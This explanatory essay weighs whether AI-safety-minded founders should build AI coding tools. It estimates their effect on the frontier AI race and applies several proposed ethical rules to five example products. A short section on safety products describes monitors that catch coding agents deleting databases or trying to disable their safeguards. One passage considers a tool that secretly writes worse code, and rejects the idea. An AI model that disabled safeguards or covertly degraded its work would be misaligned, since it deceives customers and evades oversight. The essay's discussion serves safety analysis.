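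Suppose that 1% of the people doing frontier research use the product, that coding is 30% of their work, and that the product makes them 5% faster at it than their laboratory's own tool would. Their research would then go about 1.4% faster and the whole field's about 0.014% faster, which is a gain of 76 minutes a year. If they would otherwise code without AI, and the product doubled their coding speed, the gain would be more than 15 hours a year. The gain recurs every year that the product stays ahead, unlike the one-time shift of five minutes from $2 million in payments. If no laboratory uses the product, the gain is close to zero.

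### A ban on machine-learning engineering

The developer in the 2024 forum discussion suggested a contract clause forbidding customers from using the tool for machine-learning engineering, along with simple technical measures to make the tool bad at it. Nobody in the discussion explained what was wrong with the idea, which has a sensible aim but is much harder to carry out than it sounds.

The first difficulty is defining which work to forbid. A hospital that trains a small model to sort X-rays and a bank that trains one to spot fraud are both doing machine-learning engineering, but neither brings frontier models closer. Much of the work that does bring them closer looks like ordinary software maintenance. Anthropic describes a case in which an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, saving an engineer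 two or three days. A clause about machine learning might not cover that kind of debugging. A better clause would forbid work on training general-purpose models above a certain size, and on the computer systems used to train them, but exempt safety testing.

Then the company has to notice when someone breaks the rule. The scaffold already reads the customer's files, so it could look for common machine-learning libraries or for scripts that start jobs on hundreds of chips. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 sessions break the rule, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of innocent sessions. It would flag 45 violations and 199 innocent sessions, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong. Someone would have to read customers' private code to find the real violations, which many business customers wouldn't allow. Customers could also evade the detector by renaming files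 or asking for the work in small pieces.

The scaffold can't remove what the underlying model knows about machine learning, so it can limit the tool's help with such work mostly by refusing requests. It should refuse openly. If the tool secretly wrote worse code instead, it would put faults into a hospital's X-ray model whenever the detector wrongly flagged the hospital's requests, and customers who found out could no longer trust the tool.

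The developer recognised that the product would also have to be closed source, since anyone could delete the refusal from an open version. A licence with such a ban wouldn't count as open source anyway, because the standard definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude a field of work.

A broad ban could cost the example product $500,000 a year if a tenth of its $5 million in subscriptions came from companies that train models of some kind. Those customers could easily replace the product, since a free scaffold does about as well as Claude Code on benchmarks. So even a ban that worked perfectly would only take away the product's advantage over the next best tool, which was worth 76 minutes a year in the example above. The company's payments to its supplier would barely change.

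The clause still has some use as a public statement, and it gives the company grounds to close an account. Model suppliers already ban customers from building competing models, so such terms are possible. But a founder shouldn't count on the clause to reduce the product's effect by much.

### Limits by customer or by field

Refusing to sell to particular companies is simpler than the broad ban. A founder can list the dozen or so organisations that train frontier models and decline business from them and their contractors. The company can check the list against billing details and email addresses without reading anyone's code. An employee could still sign up with a personal account, but a laboratory is unlikely to let many staff put its most valuable code into a tool it has no contract for. If laboratories account for 1% of subscriptions, the limit costs the company $50,000 a year, a tenth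 of what the ban might cost, and it still avoids most of the same contribution to the AI race. The list needs regular updates, because a customer that only builds on models today may be training its own next year.

The other approach is to make a product that AI laboratories have little reason to want. A tool for accounting systems could come with tax rules, bank file formats and tests that check whether the books balance. A tool for old business code could specialise in COBOL, a language from 1959 that still runs many payrolls and bank ledgers. The seller doesn't have to police its customers, because a laboratory founded in 2021, for example, has no decades-old payroll code to maintain.

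There may be more room to help in these fields too. The 12% gain in older code at He and colleagues' company suggests that general tools help less there, although the company's oldest code dates only from 2012 and its newer projects also used more modern technology. METR's first trial found the same weakness in large, mature projects, but it tested much older models. A specialised product that worked well on such code would give customers something they can't already get from Claude Code.

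A product built for one field has a smaller market, and the founder gives up the chance to become the next Cursor. The product may also still help laboratories build AI. A method that lets an agent trace one payment through two million lines of COBOL might work just as well on the code that trains a model, and a laboratory could copy it. The founder can test for this by running the product on an ordinary machine-learning project and comparing it with Claude Code on the same model. If the product does no better, its advantage comes from its knowledge of the field, and a laboratory would gain almost nothing by buying it.

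## What changes if you stay out, and what the profits could do

If a founder decides not to build a coding product, some of its would-be customers will buy another tool that runs on the same models, so part of the product's effect on the race will happen anyway. Only the part that wouldn't have happened without this founder, the counterfactual share, should count against building it. The same discount applies to most of the good the product would do.

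### What the supplier would have earned anyway

Take the product that collects $5 million a year and pays its supplier $2 million. The founder can estimate the counterfactual share by guessing what customers would do with the $5 million if the product didn't exist. They might spend it like this:

- $0.8 million on the supplier's own coding tool, all of which the supplier would receive.
- $1.5 million on rival products that also pay the supplier 40 cents of each dollar, which comes to $0.6 million.
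- $2.7 million on things that earn the supplier nothing.

The supplier would then receive $1.4 million without the product and $2 million with it, so the product adds $600,000, or 30% of what its maker pays the supplier.

The share can also be negative. If more than $2 million of the subscription money would otherwise have gone to the supplier's own tool, the product leaves the supplier with less money. This could well be true of a product that runs on Claude and competes mainly with Claude Code. An app builder for people who have never programmed probably has a much higher share, since few of them would otherwise have paid for a model.

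The effect of staying out depends roughly on how soon a rival would launch much the same product. If the rival would launch three months later, and the product would last five years, staying out removes only about 5% of its effect. Some gaps in the market stay open far longer than three months. Businesses took payments online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this easy for programmers to set up, dates from 2010. The market for coding tools is much more crowded. Mytton (2026), in *The hard part was never building*, reports that his newsletter for developers now receives tens of new tools every day, up from perhaps a couple a week at the start of the year. Most of these tools may never find many customers, so their number shows that people try obvious ideas quickly, but not that they carry them out well.

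In a crowded niche, the founder adds little harm but also does little good for customers, who would soon have had a similar tool. But the rival who would have taken the niche probably wouldn't have given away half the profits, so almost all of the founder's donations are extra. Crowding also makes profits less likely, though, because customers can easily switch to something cheaper.

Investors are often easier to replace than founders. If a company has more offers of money than it can accept, one investor who stays out changes almost nothing.

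### Displacement

Taking a niche might also push other people towards AI labs. Suppose a founder builds a tool for repairing old payroll code. Someone who would have built that tool makes a code reviewer instead, the person who would have made the code reviewer makes an agent, and the person who would have made the agent joins OpenAI as a research scientist.

One reply is that such a chain would take years, because news of a rival spreads slowly and people take time to change their plans. The other payroll founder would more likely build the tool anyway, lose after six months and go back to an ordinary programming job, or perhaps take up safety research. The counterargument is that someone who loses their first choice is more likely to advance AI capabilities than to work on safety, especially while capabilities work pays more.

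That answer seems right about the direction, and coding founders are closer to the AI labs than most founders are. Google hired the people behind Windsurf and more than a dozen of Mechanize's engineers. But those teams had built something Google wanted, so they are poor examples of people whom a competitor drove out of the market.

The size of the effect depends on how much one more researcher matters. Suppose 5,000 people do frontier research, and one more adds half as much as the average researcher. Research would then run 0.01% faster and be about 105 minutes ahead after two years. If taking the niche has a 2% chance of sending one extra person to a laboratory for those two years, the expected speedup is about two minutes.

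The founder's hiring could easily matter more. A company that employs one engineer who would otherwise have spent those two years at a laboratory delays research by 105 minutes, far more than its payments speed it up. That benefit disappears if the engineer learns to build agents at the start-up and then takes the skill to a laboratory. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* similarly argues that companies founded to make AI safer might draw talent and money away from companies that ignore the problem.

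### Would another employee do the same work?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that an engineer has little reason to take a job just because someone else would do the work otherwise. Companies offer jobs to the people they expect to do best, so the next candidate would probably do the work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another applicant increases the total work done. And if the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives a strong reason not to do it even if someone else would.

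The guide's rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. The non-profit considers building applications less likely to do this than training larger models, though it acknowledges that good products attract investment. It recommends some AI product companies as alternatives to the laboratories, provided that they don't bring transformative AI closer. It last substantially updated this advice in August 2024, before coding agents wrote most of Anthropic's code, so an engineer can't assume that a coding company still meets that condition.

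Most employees of a small coding company speed up the AI race very little. If the example product's payments speed it up by 1.5 minutes (30% of five), and an engineer makes the company 5% more successful than the next candidate would, the engineer's contribution is 4.5 seconds. Two years of frontier research at a laboratory would contribute over a thousand times as much. Someone choosing between the two jobs has a good reason to prefer the coding company. The comparison could change if the engineer invents new ways to run agents and a laboratory copies them.

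80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* shows how much informed people disagree. The non-profit asked 22 experts whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and printed the 11 replies it received. One expert thought the skills a junior person gains probably do more good than their work does harm, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful. Another thought applying machine learning to a real-world problem deserves less scrutiny than making large models cheaper to train. A third approved only of companies that keep their research closed, don't push the edge of capabilities and don't attract newcomers by making AI look hugely profitable.

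The last of those conditions would rule out a coding company that is famous for its growth, even if its technology is ordinary. The advice also predates coding agents, which have made it harder to separate applying AI from improving it.

A job can also change what a person believes. One of the 11 experts wouldn't be surprised if someone joined a laboratory to learn, made friends there and came to think the risk was overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises engineers against joining laboratories, partly because financial incentives push people there to play down the long-term consequences of building ever larger models. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes the danger seriously but still left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to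 Anthropic*, he explains that he thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but he doesn't consider that decisive, since one person's work can do good inside a company that does harm. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value.

Employees of coding companies have a milder version of his problem. Their shares tend to gain value when frontier models improve, which makes it tempting to believe that faster improvement is safe.

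### What the company could do with its success

Customers gain whatever the tool is worth to them beyond its price. If they would have paid $8 million a year for a tool that costs them $5 million, they gain $3 million a year. At a counterfactual share of 30%, the founder is responsible for $900,000 of that. This is close to the expected donations in the calculation below, but a dollar saved by an insurance company does much less good than a dollar given to an effective charity. If it does a tenth as much, the $900,000 does as much good as $90,000 in donations.

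The larger hope is usually the donations. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* argues that many charities lack money, that founders who share their aims could supply it, and that a fast-growing company teaches skills and brings connections useful later. One reader replied with their own model. They had been choosing between a programme for people who start companies in order to donate and a job as technical head of a charity.

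In the model, a founder had a 20% to 60% chance of getting into a start-up programme such as Y Combinator, and a Y Combinator company had an 11% to 16% chance of a substantial exit, meaning a sale or stock-market listing. A founder's chance of doing both was therefore about 2% to 10%. Estimated donations at exit were about $2 million for the median company and $56 million on average.

If at most 16% of companies reach an exit, the median company donates nothing, so the $2 million can only describe companies that do reach one. A few enormous successes account for nearly all of the average. The model also gave a 5% chance of more than $11 billion, which alone would make the average at least $550 million, so something is wrong with its figures for the largest outcomes. The reader took the charity job, partly because they had tried earning money to give away before and found it too demoralising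 to work hard at.

Running a company might prepare someone to build a safety organisation, though this experience helps only if they eventually use it that way. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author has founded such an organisation and admits the conflict of interest, argues that the field is short of people who can do this. Applications to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold.

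Influence over the supplier is worth much less, because a customer that provides 0.003% of a laboratory's revenue has no real leverage over its safety policy.

All of these gains may come too late. If a founder expects to sell the company in eight years and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that donations will still help by then, they should count only a quarter of the money. Giving from each year's profits avoids some of the wait, but most young companies put their profits back into growth.

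The founder may also become less willing to give the money away, since people who intend to donate half of a future fortune can find it harder once they have it. A founder who raises money by selling shares gives up some control over when the company is sold and what the buyer does with it.

### Products that serve safety directly

A founder who can build coding tools can also build tools that make coding agents safer, and the benefit of those tools doesn't depend on future donations. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, argues that some products can both make money and reduce the risk from very capable AI. It lists companies that interpret what happens inside models, test computer security, attack models to find their weaknesses or insure against AI risks. Apollo is building a product to monitor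 and control coding agents.

A monitor of this kind reads an agent's planned commands and results, and stops or reports actions such as deleting a customer's database. Businesses will pay for that today. The same methods might later catch a more capable agent that tries to disable its safeguards, if future systems are similar enough to current ones. According to the post, its whole case rests on this assumption, and anyone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory should reject it.

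If such products are profitable, other companies might supply them anyway. The post answers that safety products have to prepare for dangers before customers experience them, and that people who only want profit wouldn't understand those dangers well or start early enough. This is plausible for rare and catastrophic failures, but less so for deleted databases, which many software companies have an ordinary reason to prevent.

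The bigger worry is that the company will drift towards selling whatever laboratories pay most for. The post describes a company that sells safety tests, then finds that its customers also want capability tests and RL environments, which earn more. Its founders could tell themselves that the extra income pays for more safety work. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic predicted that encouraging young people to start safety companies would mostly produce companies selling RL environments vaguely related to safety. The author replied that he knew of only two such companies from the field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that environments had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that more such companies would follow.

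Google's deal for Mechanize makes the critic's prediction more believable, because founders can now see how much a laboratory might pay. Safety products can also speed up the race without any drift, because customers who trust a monitor may let agents do more work and so pay the laboratories more. But unlike an ordinary coding agent, a monitor also makes that work safer.

### The break-even sum

To compare donations with a shift in time, a founder can ask how much a day's delay is worth. Here that means the size of donation that would do as much good as delaying advanced AI by one day. Going ahead pays if a day is worth less than this amount:

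**break-even value of a day = expected donations ÷ net shift in days**

Suppose the founder has a 5% chance of making $40 million, perhaps by owning a fifth of a company that sells for $200 million, and will give half of it away. Expected donations are 0.05 × $40 million × 0.5, or $1 million. The payments bring progress forward by five minutes, but only 30% of that, or 1.5 minutes, wouldn't happen if the founder stayed out. A day contains 960 periods of 1.5 minutes, so going ahead is worthwhile if a day's delay is worth less than $960 million.

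If a laboratory also copies an idea from the product, bringing the total shift to one hour, the same 30% share leaves 18 minutes and the break-even value falls to $80 million. The table changes one assumption at a time. The bottom three rows use the earlier estimates for ideas and RL environments, which already subtract what would have happened anyway.

| Case | Net shift | Going ahead pays if a day is worth less than |
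|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1.5 minutes | $960 million |
| Only a 1% chance of success, or only a tenth given away | 1.5 minutes | $192 million |
| Nobody else would have served these customers | 5 minutes | $288 million |
| Total shift of an hour, 30% counterfactual | 18 minutes | $80 million |
| A copied idea that makes agents 1% more productive | 86 minutes | $17 million |
| RL environments, 0.1% of the market for five years | 4.4 hours | $5.5 million |
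| A copied idea that makes agents 10% more productive | 14 hours | $1.7 million |

Assuming that every attempt causes a five-minute shift is pessimistic, because companies that fail pay their suppliers little. A company that sells for $200 million might pay its suppliers $8 million a year and cause a 20-minute shift. If an attempt has a 5% chance of that outcome and otherwise causes almost no shift, the expected shift is one minute, which raises the first break-even value to $4.8 billion. The biggest successes would bring in most of the donations but also cause most of the speed-up.

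The value of delaying AI by a day depends on how dangerous AI is and where the donations go. In the earlier example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, a month's delay saves about 1.7 million lives in expectation and loses a million, a net gain of about 22,000 lives a day. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, a day's delay is worth about $110 million in donations to that charity. At that rate, donating the profits would easily outweigh the harm of speeding up AI for the ordinary product, but not for the product that brings AI forward by an hour.

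Now suppose the same person would donate to AI safety. If all safety work costs $1 billion a year, a day of it costs about $2.7 million. If the extra day for legislators and testers is worth the same amount, a day's delay is worth about $5.5 million. Extra money probably does less than the average dollar already spent, because funders choose the best projects first. If an extra dollar does a tenth as much, a day's delay is worth $55 million in donations. The product with the one-hour shift would now pass, but the idea that makes agents 10% more productive fails at either value.

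Someone who starts from 0.5% would want AI sooner anyway and could go ahead without donating anything. Giving weight to future generations, however, could raise the value of a day by many orders of magnitude. That value varies more than any other input, so two careful founders with the same product can reach opposite answers and both be consistent.

A founder can do little to settle that question but has much more control over the length of the shift. Moving from a product that only pays for a model to one that gives the laboratories a valuable new method lowers the break-even value more than 500-fold. Keeping such a method private, or not selling training environments, matters more than whether the founder gives away half the money or all of it.

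### Why gains and harms may not cancel

A positive total may not justify going ahead, because the people who gain aren't the people who bear the risk. The founder and customers take part by choice, but nobody asks everyone else whether they accept a faster race. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* notes that almost everyone thinks it is wrong to kill one person for their organs, even to save five others. It recommends against jobs that directly cause serious harm, including jobs that people take in order to donate their earnings.

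The guide also gives a rough impression that many philosophers would allow an otherwise forbidden harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large, though some would accept 10 times and others would want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough.

If a day's delay is worth $110 million, the ordinary product's 1.5-minute speed-up does about $115,000 of harm. The expected donations are $1 million, nearly nine times as much. That is enough if the speed-up counts as a side effect, but not if the founder requires donations to outweigh harm by a hundred to one.

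For an ordinary coding product, "side effect" seems the right description. The company would be just as happy to sell its tool if models never improved again. A company that sells RL environments can't say this, because its customers are paying for better models. It should therefore have to meet the stricter standard.

Consent is a harder issue. When the benefits are less than 100 times the harms, the guide suggests that it's probably best not to take a job if the people it harms haven't agreed, though this depends on the situation. If that rule applied to every small risk, it would forbid driving to work, since pedestrians haven't agreed to the danger either. Societies accept driving partly because they limit speeds and require drivers to carry insurance. No comparable rules make a coding company pay for its contribution to the race.

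The guide also gives practical reasons for caution. An unusually favourable estimate is probably too favourable, particularly when the person who made it stands to get rich. A respected person who takes the job may also encourage others to do the same without donating. A founder can allow for an inflated estimate by asking someone with no shares in the company to redo it, and by going ahead only if the benefits still outweigh the harms by a wide margin.

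Where the money goes also matters for fairness. Donations to a health charity may save many lives, but they do nothing for most of the people a faster race endangers. Donations that reduce the risk from AI help those people, and so come closer to compensating them.

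## The proposed rules, applied to the same five products

The estimates so far take a lot of work and depend on many guesses, so a founder may want a simpler way to tell acceptable products from harmful ones. People who worry about AI risk have proposed several rules, but they often disagree about particular companies. The founder who opened the 2025 discussion *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* had gone back and forth for three years about what to build. Different people gave them opposite answers, and sometimes the same person's answer changed within a month. The founder asked whether scaffold companies or sellers of training environments were harmful no matter what else they did, and none of the replies gave a verdict on training environments.

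Applying six of the proposed rules to the same five imaginary products shows where the rules differ:

- An accounting tool repairs the code of one accounting system, using a rented frontier model.
- A general coding agent also runs on a rented model, and anyone can buy it.
- An open-source scaffold is free to download and works with any model.
- A supplier of RL environments sells training tasks to laboratories.
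- A monitor checks the work of coding agents and blocks harmful actions. Its customers are businesses that use such agents.

### Using models and advancing them

In March 2023, *AI Capabilities vs. AI Products* proposed separating companies that advance the state of the art in AI from companies that merely use it. Its example of the second kind is the maker of an app that counts calories from photographs of meals. The maker may call itself an AI company, but it only writes instructions for a model that someone else trained. The post compares worrying about such a company to seeing more Korean firms deliver cookies by car and worrying about Korean carmakers as a result.

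The post gives arguments on both sides and leaves the ethical question open. One reader said that companies that only commercialise existing models don't meaningfully increase the risk. They thought building AI products was a fine way to gain skills for safety research, but advancing capabilities for that purpose was a bad idea. The resulting use-only rule lets a company build on models as long as it doesn't improve them.

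The rule is weak because a company can push others to improve models without improving any itself. In *Should people build productizations of open source AI models*, a founder describes HoloAI, a site for writing interactive stories that they and a partner built in 2021 on an open model. They didn't train a foundation model, pay OpenAI or release code that would work with other models. In early 2022 the founder came to see AI research as "the worst thing you could possibly be doing", and the partners stopped improving the site. The founder later doubted that HoloAI had done any harm, but pointed out that some of its competitors did pay OpenAI and now had to find a way to stay ahead.

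HoloAI was too small for this to matter much, but the same pressure is probably stronger among coding products.

The rule also doesn't fully account for scaffolds. A company that gives a rented model new tools and lets it run unattended for a week may create a more dangerous system than the model alone, without training anything. A company's status under the rule can also change, as Cursor's did when it began training models.

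### Habryka's exception and narrow services

Oliver Habryka's rule is that almost all start-ups are good for the world, except those that bet on building very powerful general AI or on speeding up AI-driven research. In the 2025 discussion, he said this exception matters so much among people who worry about AI because they differ from other founders mainly in expecting those two technologies to arrive. That expectation is their advantage as investors and entrepreneurs, so when they look for the most profitable company to start, they tend to end up building the technologies they fear.

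Habryka illustrated the rule with Elicit, a tool that helps researchers find and summarise papers. He didn't think Elicit was bringing powerful AI much closer, making the eventual jump in capability more abrupt, or using up the political goodwill that people will need to coordinate. He wasn't certain it was good overall, only that it wasn't making the world much worse. He also acknowledged that even an art generator might do net harm by drawing investment into AI.

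It is hard to decide how much help with AI research is too much. In *Opinions on whether it’s positive/negative to build tools like Cursor / Codebuff / Replit?*, the developer quoted one possible threshold from Anthropic's safety policy of the time. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling. A coding product that speeds up the whole field by 0.014%, as in the earlier example, is far below that threshold. But Anthropic wrote the threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a company could do a lot of harm without reaching it.

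Habryka's exception is easiest to apply to a company like the environment supplier, whose business plan depends on better AI research, and much harder to apply to one that helps AI researchers only because they are programmers.

Another participant in the discussion set a stricter condition and approved only of narrow AI companies that provide useful services and have almost no chance of accelerating general AI. The accounting tool fits this description well. The participant condemned only general frontier companies, which leaves a general coding agent neither approved nor condemned.

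"Almost no chance" also needs interpretation. A company that pays a frontier laboratory $2 million a year almost certainly speeds it up, if only by minutes. If any acceleration disqualified a company, nearly every product built on a rented frontier model would fail. The condition makes more sense as a limit on the size of the effect, but the founder would then still have to estimate that size.

### A checklist for safety research

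*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that people who claim to make AI safer should improve safety more than general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and making sequences of decisions. A more intelligent model can avoid some accidents, but it can also do more damage if its goals are bad or someone misuses it. Raising safety and capability together therefore doesn't clearly reduce the risk.

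The proposed rules recommend measuring both safety and capability. Suppose a coding agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and also tries to run 10 harmful commands. One monitor blocks eight of those commands, and the agent still completes 70 tasks. A second monitor also blocks eight, but tells the agent what it did wrong, so the agent tries again and completes 76 tasks. Customers would probably prefer the second monitor, but by this standard the first is the clearer safety improvement, because the second also makes the agent more capable.

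Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the standard into a questionnaire of 15 questions. The first eight are about long-term effects on safety, and for the monitor they go roughly like this:

1. How does the work reduce the risk of catastrophe? The monitor stops agents before they do serious damage.
2. Which dangers does it reduce directly? Agents that break into computers or game their instructions.
3. Which contributing factors does it improve? It gives companies records of incidents and near misses.
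4. In what future situation could it prevent many deaths? An agent tries to disable the safeguards on a hospital's or power company's computers, and the monitor catches it.
5. Are the results fragile? They are if the company has tested the monitor only on old or weak agents.
6. Is it implausible that a machine could greatly outperform people at the task? No, since people can't read the commands of thousands of agents at once.
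7. Does it depend heavily on human reliability? It does if a tired employee has to review every warning.
8. Does it sacrifice capability or economic value? It does if it often blocks harmless work, in which case competition will tempt customers to turn it off.

The next six questions compare safety with capability. Plausible answers for the general coding agent and the monitor are very different:

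| Question | General coding agent | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How does it improve safety more than capability? | It probably doesn't | It blocks harmful actions without making the agent more skilled |
| How could it hasten general capabilities or catastrophe? | Laboratories copy its methods or use it to write training code | Customers trust agents with more work |
| Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | Yes, coding | Mostly no |
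| Does it improve general abilities such as planning, reasoning or following instructions? | Yes, if its scaffold works well | No, unless it helps the agent correct itself |
| Do general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in people? | Probably | Probably, since spotting bad code takes expertise |
| Does any safety gain come through greater capability? | Yes, if there is one | Partly, if the monitor needs a stronger model |

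The last question leaves room for clarifications. No single answer decides the matter, and the monitor does well overall without having a perfect sheet.

Hendrycks and Mazeika are skeptical of the argument that a research team with better motives than its competitors must build powerful AI first. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if someone could, they don't think that would necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety. A founder who says that a less careful company would otherwise win the coding market is making a similar argument, and a lead in that market is no easier to keep.

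The questionnaire suits research papers better than companies. An accounting tool doesn't claim to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so most of the questions have no useful answer for it.

The people filling in the sheet also judge their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika did this in two of their examples, which cover papers they co-wrote. For one paper, they acknowledged that they had made a popular software library generate text more efficiently, which helps general capabilities research. They still left the general capabilities box unticked because similar tools already existed and their contribution was small. They may well have been right, but almost any coding company could make the same excuse.

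### Protective technology first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite him and apply much the same idea to research in their standard.

The idea depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose agents that can disable ordinary safeguards are 12 months away, and monitors that can catch them are 14 months away. If a company brings the monitors forward by three months and the agents by one day, the monitors will arrive about a month before the agents. If it brings both forward by three months, the world will still be unprotected for two months.

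Later writers have applied the idea to AI itself, calling for faster development of tools for forecasting, negotiation, computer security and automated safety research. One attraction for a founder is that building such a tool doesn't require anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually does.

But some tools both protect and endanger people. A program that finds security holes in code helps banks fix them and thieves exploit them. Whether it is protective on balance depends on who gets it first and how quickly the bank can install a patch.

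People who don't worry about catastrophe will also build some protective tools, because politicians would pay for better forecasts and companies would pay for help negotiating mergers. That is a good reason to choose tools that ordinary buyers neglect. But a tool that someone else would build next year might still be worth building sooner if the dangerous technology is expected before then.

*AI safety needs startups* cites rough estimates that spending on AI capabilities is about 250 times spending on AI safety, and argues that a gap this large makes it less important to choose approaches that are unlikely to do harm. The gap is a good reason to build monitors at a larger scale, even if some turn out badly, but it doesn't make a general coding agent protective.

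### Best estimates and the consensus on risk

Christiano's rule comes from his argument that ARC Evals should publish more about what AI agents can do. He thought the decision should rest on the best available estimates of harms and benefits. Neither choice was safe by default, because publishing could speed up AI and withholding the information could leave people unprepared. He also thought small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus on risk. He believed most AI safety researchers favoured sharing the information, and said he would have had more doubts if he had learned that most opposed it.

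The second condition matters because one team's mistake is enough for a harmful tool to be built. Suppose 20 teams could each build the same harmful tool, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If they judge independently and each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they build it only when a majority thinks it is harmless, the chance falls below one in a million. People who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller, but the tool would still be more likely to get built if each team decided alone.

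Founders have no consensus on coding products to consult. Forum participants disagree, and the 2026 letter from laboratory employees doesn't mention companies that build on models. A founder would also have to decide whose opinion counts, since safety researchers, programmers and the general public might give very different answers. Christiano's rule is most useful where opposition is already widespread or where an action can't be undone, such as publishing a powerful new scaffold.

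### How the five products fare

None of the people behind these rules judged these five products, so the verdicts below are interpretations.

| Product | Use-only rule | Habryka's rule | Narrow services | Safety over capability | Protective technology first | Best estimates and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting tool | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | No safety gain | Neutral | Acceptable |
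| General coding agent | Acceptable on a rented model | Depends on its methods and buyers | Doesn't qualify | Fails | Probably fails | Depends on the estimate |
| Open-source scaffold | Unclear | Depends on how new it is | Doesn't qualify | Fails | Unclear | Acceptable if ordinary; consult others if new |
| RL environment supplier | Fails | Fails | Doesn't qualify | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
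| Monitor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Passes if measurements support it | Passes | Acceptable |

The monitor does best and the environment supplier does worst. The supplier could claim to pass the use-only rule, since a company like Mechanize doesn't train models either, but that reading defeats the rule's purpose because customers pay the supplier to help them advance the state of the art. Its position under Christiano's rule is slightly less clear. Many people who worry about AI risk condemned Mechanize, but some defended it, and no one polled the group. Founders who think AI poses little risk might also reach a favourable estimate of their own.

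The accounting tool meets every rule that sets a minimum standard, but it earns no credit for safety. Habryka thinks that is fine. He objected to a culture in which everything people do has to be good for AI safety in particular, since most companies do good by solving their customers' problems. Another participant answered that the discussion was meant to be about start-ups that aim to help with safety. Both have a point, and the right standard can depend on what a founder claims. A founder who offers an accounting tool as useful software needs only to avoid doing serious harm, but one who recruits staff or raises donations by saying that a product makes AI safer should have to show that it does.

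The open-source scaffold is hard to classify because the same quality makes it both useful for safety and risky. It helps evaluators only if it brings out more of a model's ability than existing scaffolds do, and releasing such a scaffold gives everyone a more capable agent. An ordinary scaffold avoids most of the risk but gives evaluators little new.

### The general coding agent

People disagree about general coding agents partly because the name covers companies with very different effects. Suppose one version of the example product has an ordinary scaffold and isn't sold to frontier laboratories. Its payments speed up the race by about 1.5 minutes, after subtracting what would have happened anyway. A second version has a new method that all the leading laboratories copy, and 1% of frontier researchers use the product. On the earlier assumptions, the copied method adds 86 minutes and the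 researchers' use adds up to 76 minutes in the first year. In total, the second version speeds up the race by as much as two and three-quarter hours, over 100 times as much as the first.

Both versions run on rented models, so the use-only rule allows both. Neither makes AI safer, so both fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. Neither rule distinguishes a product that adds a minute and a half from one that adds hours. Habryka's exception does better, because the second version speeds up AI research and the first barely does. Christiano's approach can also compare the two, if the founder is willing to put a value on a day's delay and work out the break-even sum.

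The 2025 discussion lists Cursor and Replit under "neutral / debatable", but that doesn't resolve this. The list describes them as companies that apply AI to a specific problem without making it more capable in general. That description would fit the first version but not the second, and it no longer fits Cursor. The same heading also covers laboratories that keep up with the frontier while investing heavily in safety, with Anthropic as the example. A company can therefore be listed there because it has little effect, or because it has a large effect and people disagree about whether that effect is good.

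Under the list's definition, a company is harmful if it shortens the time until powerful AI without a compensating benefit. The owner of a general coding agent could come to meet that definition if laboratories adopted the agent's methods, even if the owner changed nothing.

Most founders could reasonably go ahead with the first version. Its effect is tiny, many similar products exist, and a founder who wants to do more good can give away the profits. The second version needs a much stronger justification, and its founder should either keep the method private or get opinions from people with no stake in the company.

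### What makes a rule usable

Outsiders can check the use-only rule fairly easily, because they can usually find out whether a company trains its own models. Checking still isn't automatic; in Cursor's case, confirmation came from the laboratory whose open model Cursor had built on.

Habryka's exception is harder to check, since companies rarely publish their customer lists. A founder could help by naming the laboratories the company won't sell to and letting an auditor compare that list with the company's billing records. A contract clause that forbids customers from using the product for machine-learning engineering is also hard to check, because only the company can see whether they obey it.

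If a company publishes its tests, outsiders can repeat the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Outsiders can also redo a published estimate of costs and benefits with different assumptions. But nobody can check a forecast that a monitor will arrive before the agents it has to stop, at least until either the monitor or the agents arrive.

A usable rule also has to work even when the founder wants to get rich. *AI Capabilities vs. AI Products* warns that "power and money are addictive" in response to the argument that people who care about safety should gain money and influence in the industry. It points out that people who cared deeply about safety founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI safety needs startups* accepts that Anthropic began as a safety company and now clearly speeds up frontier AI development. But it adds that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits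 on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that there are too few examples to conclude that for-profit safety companies generally go wrong.

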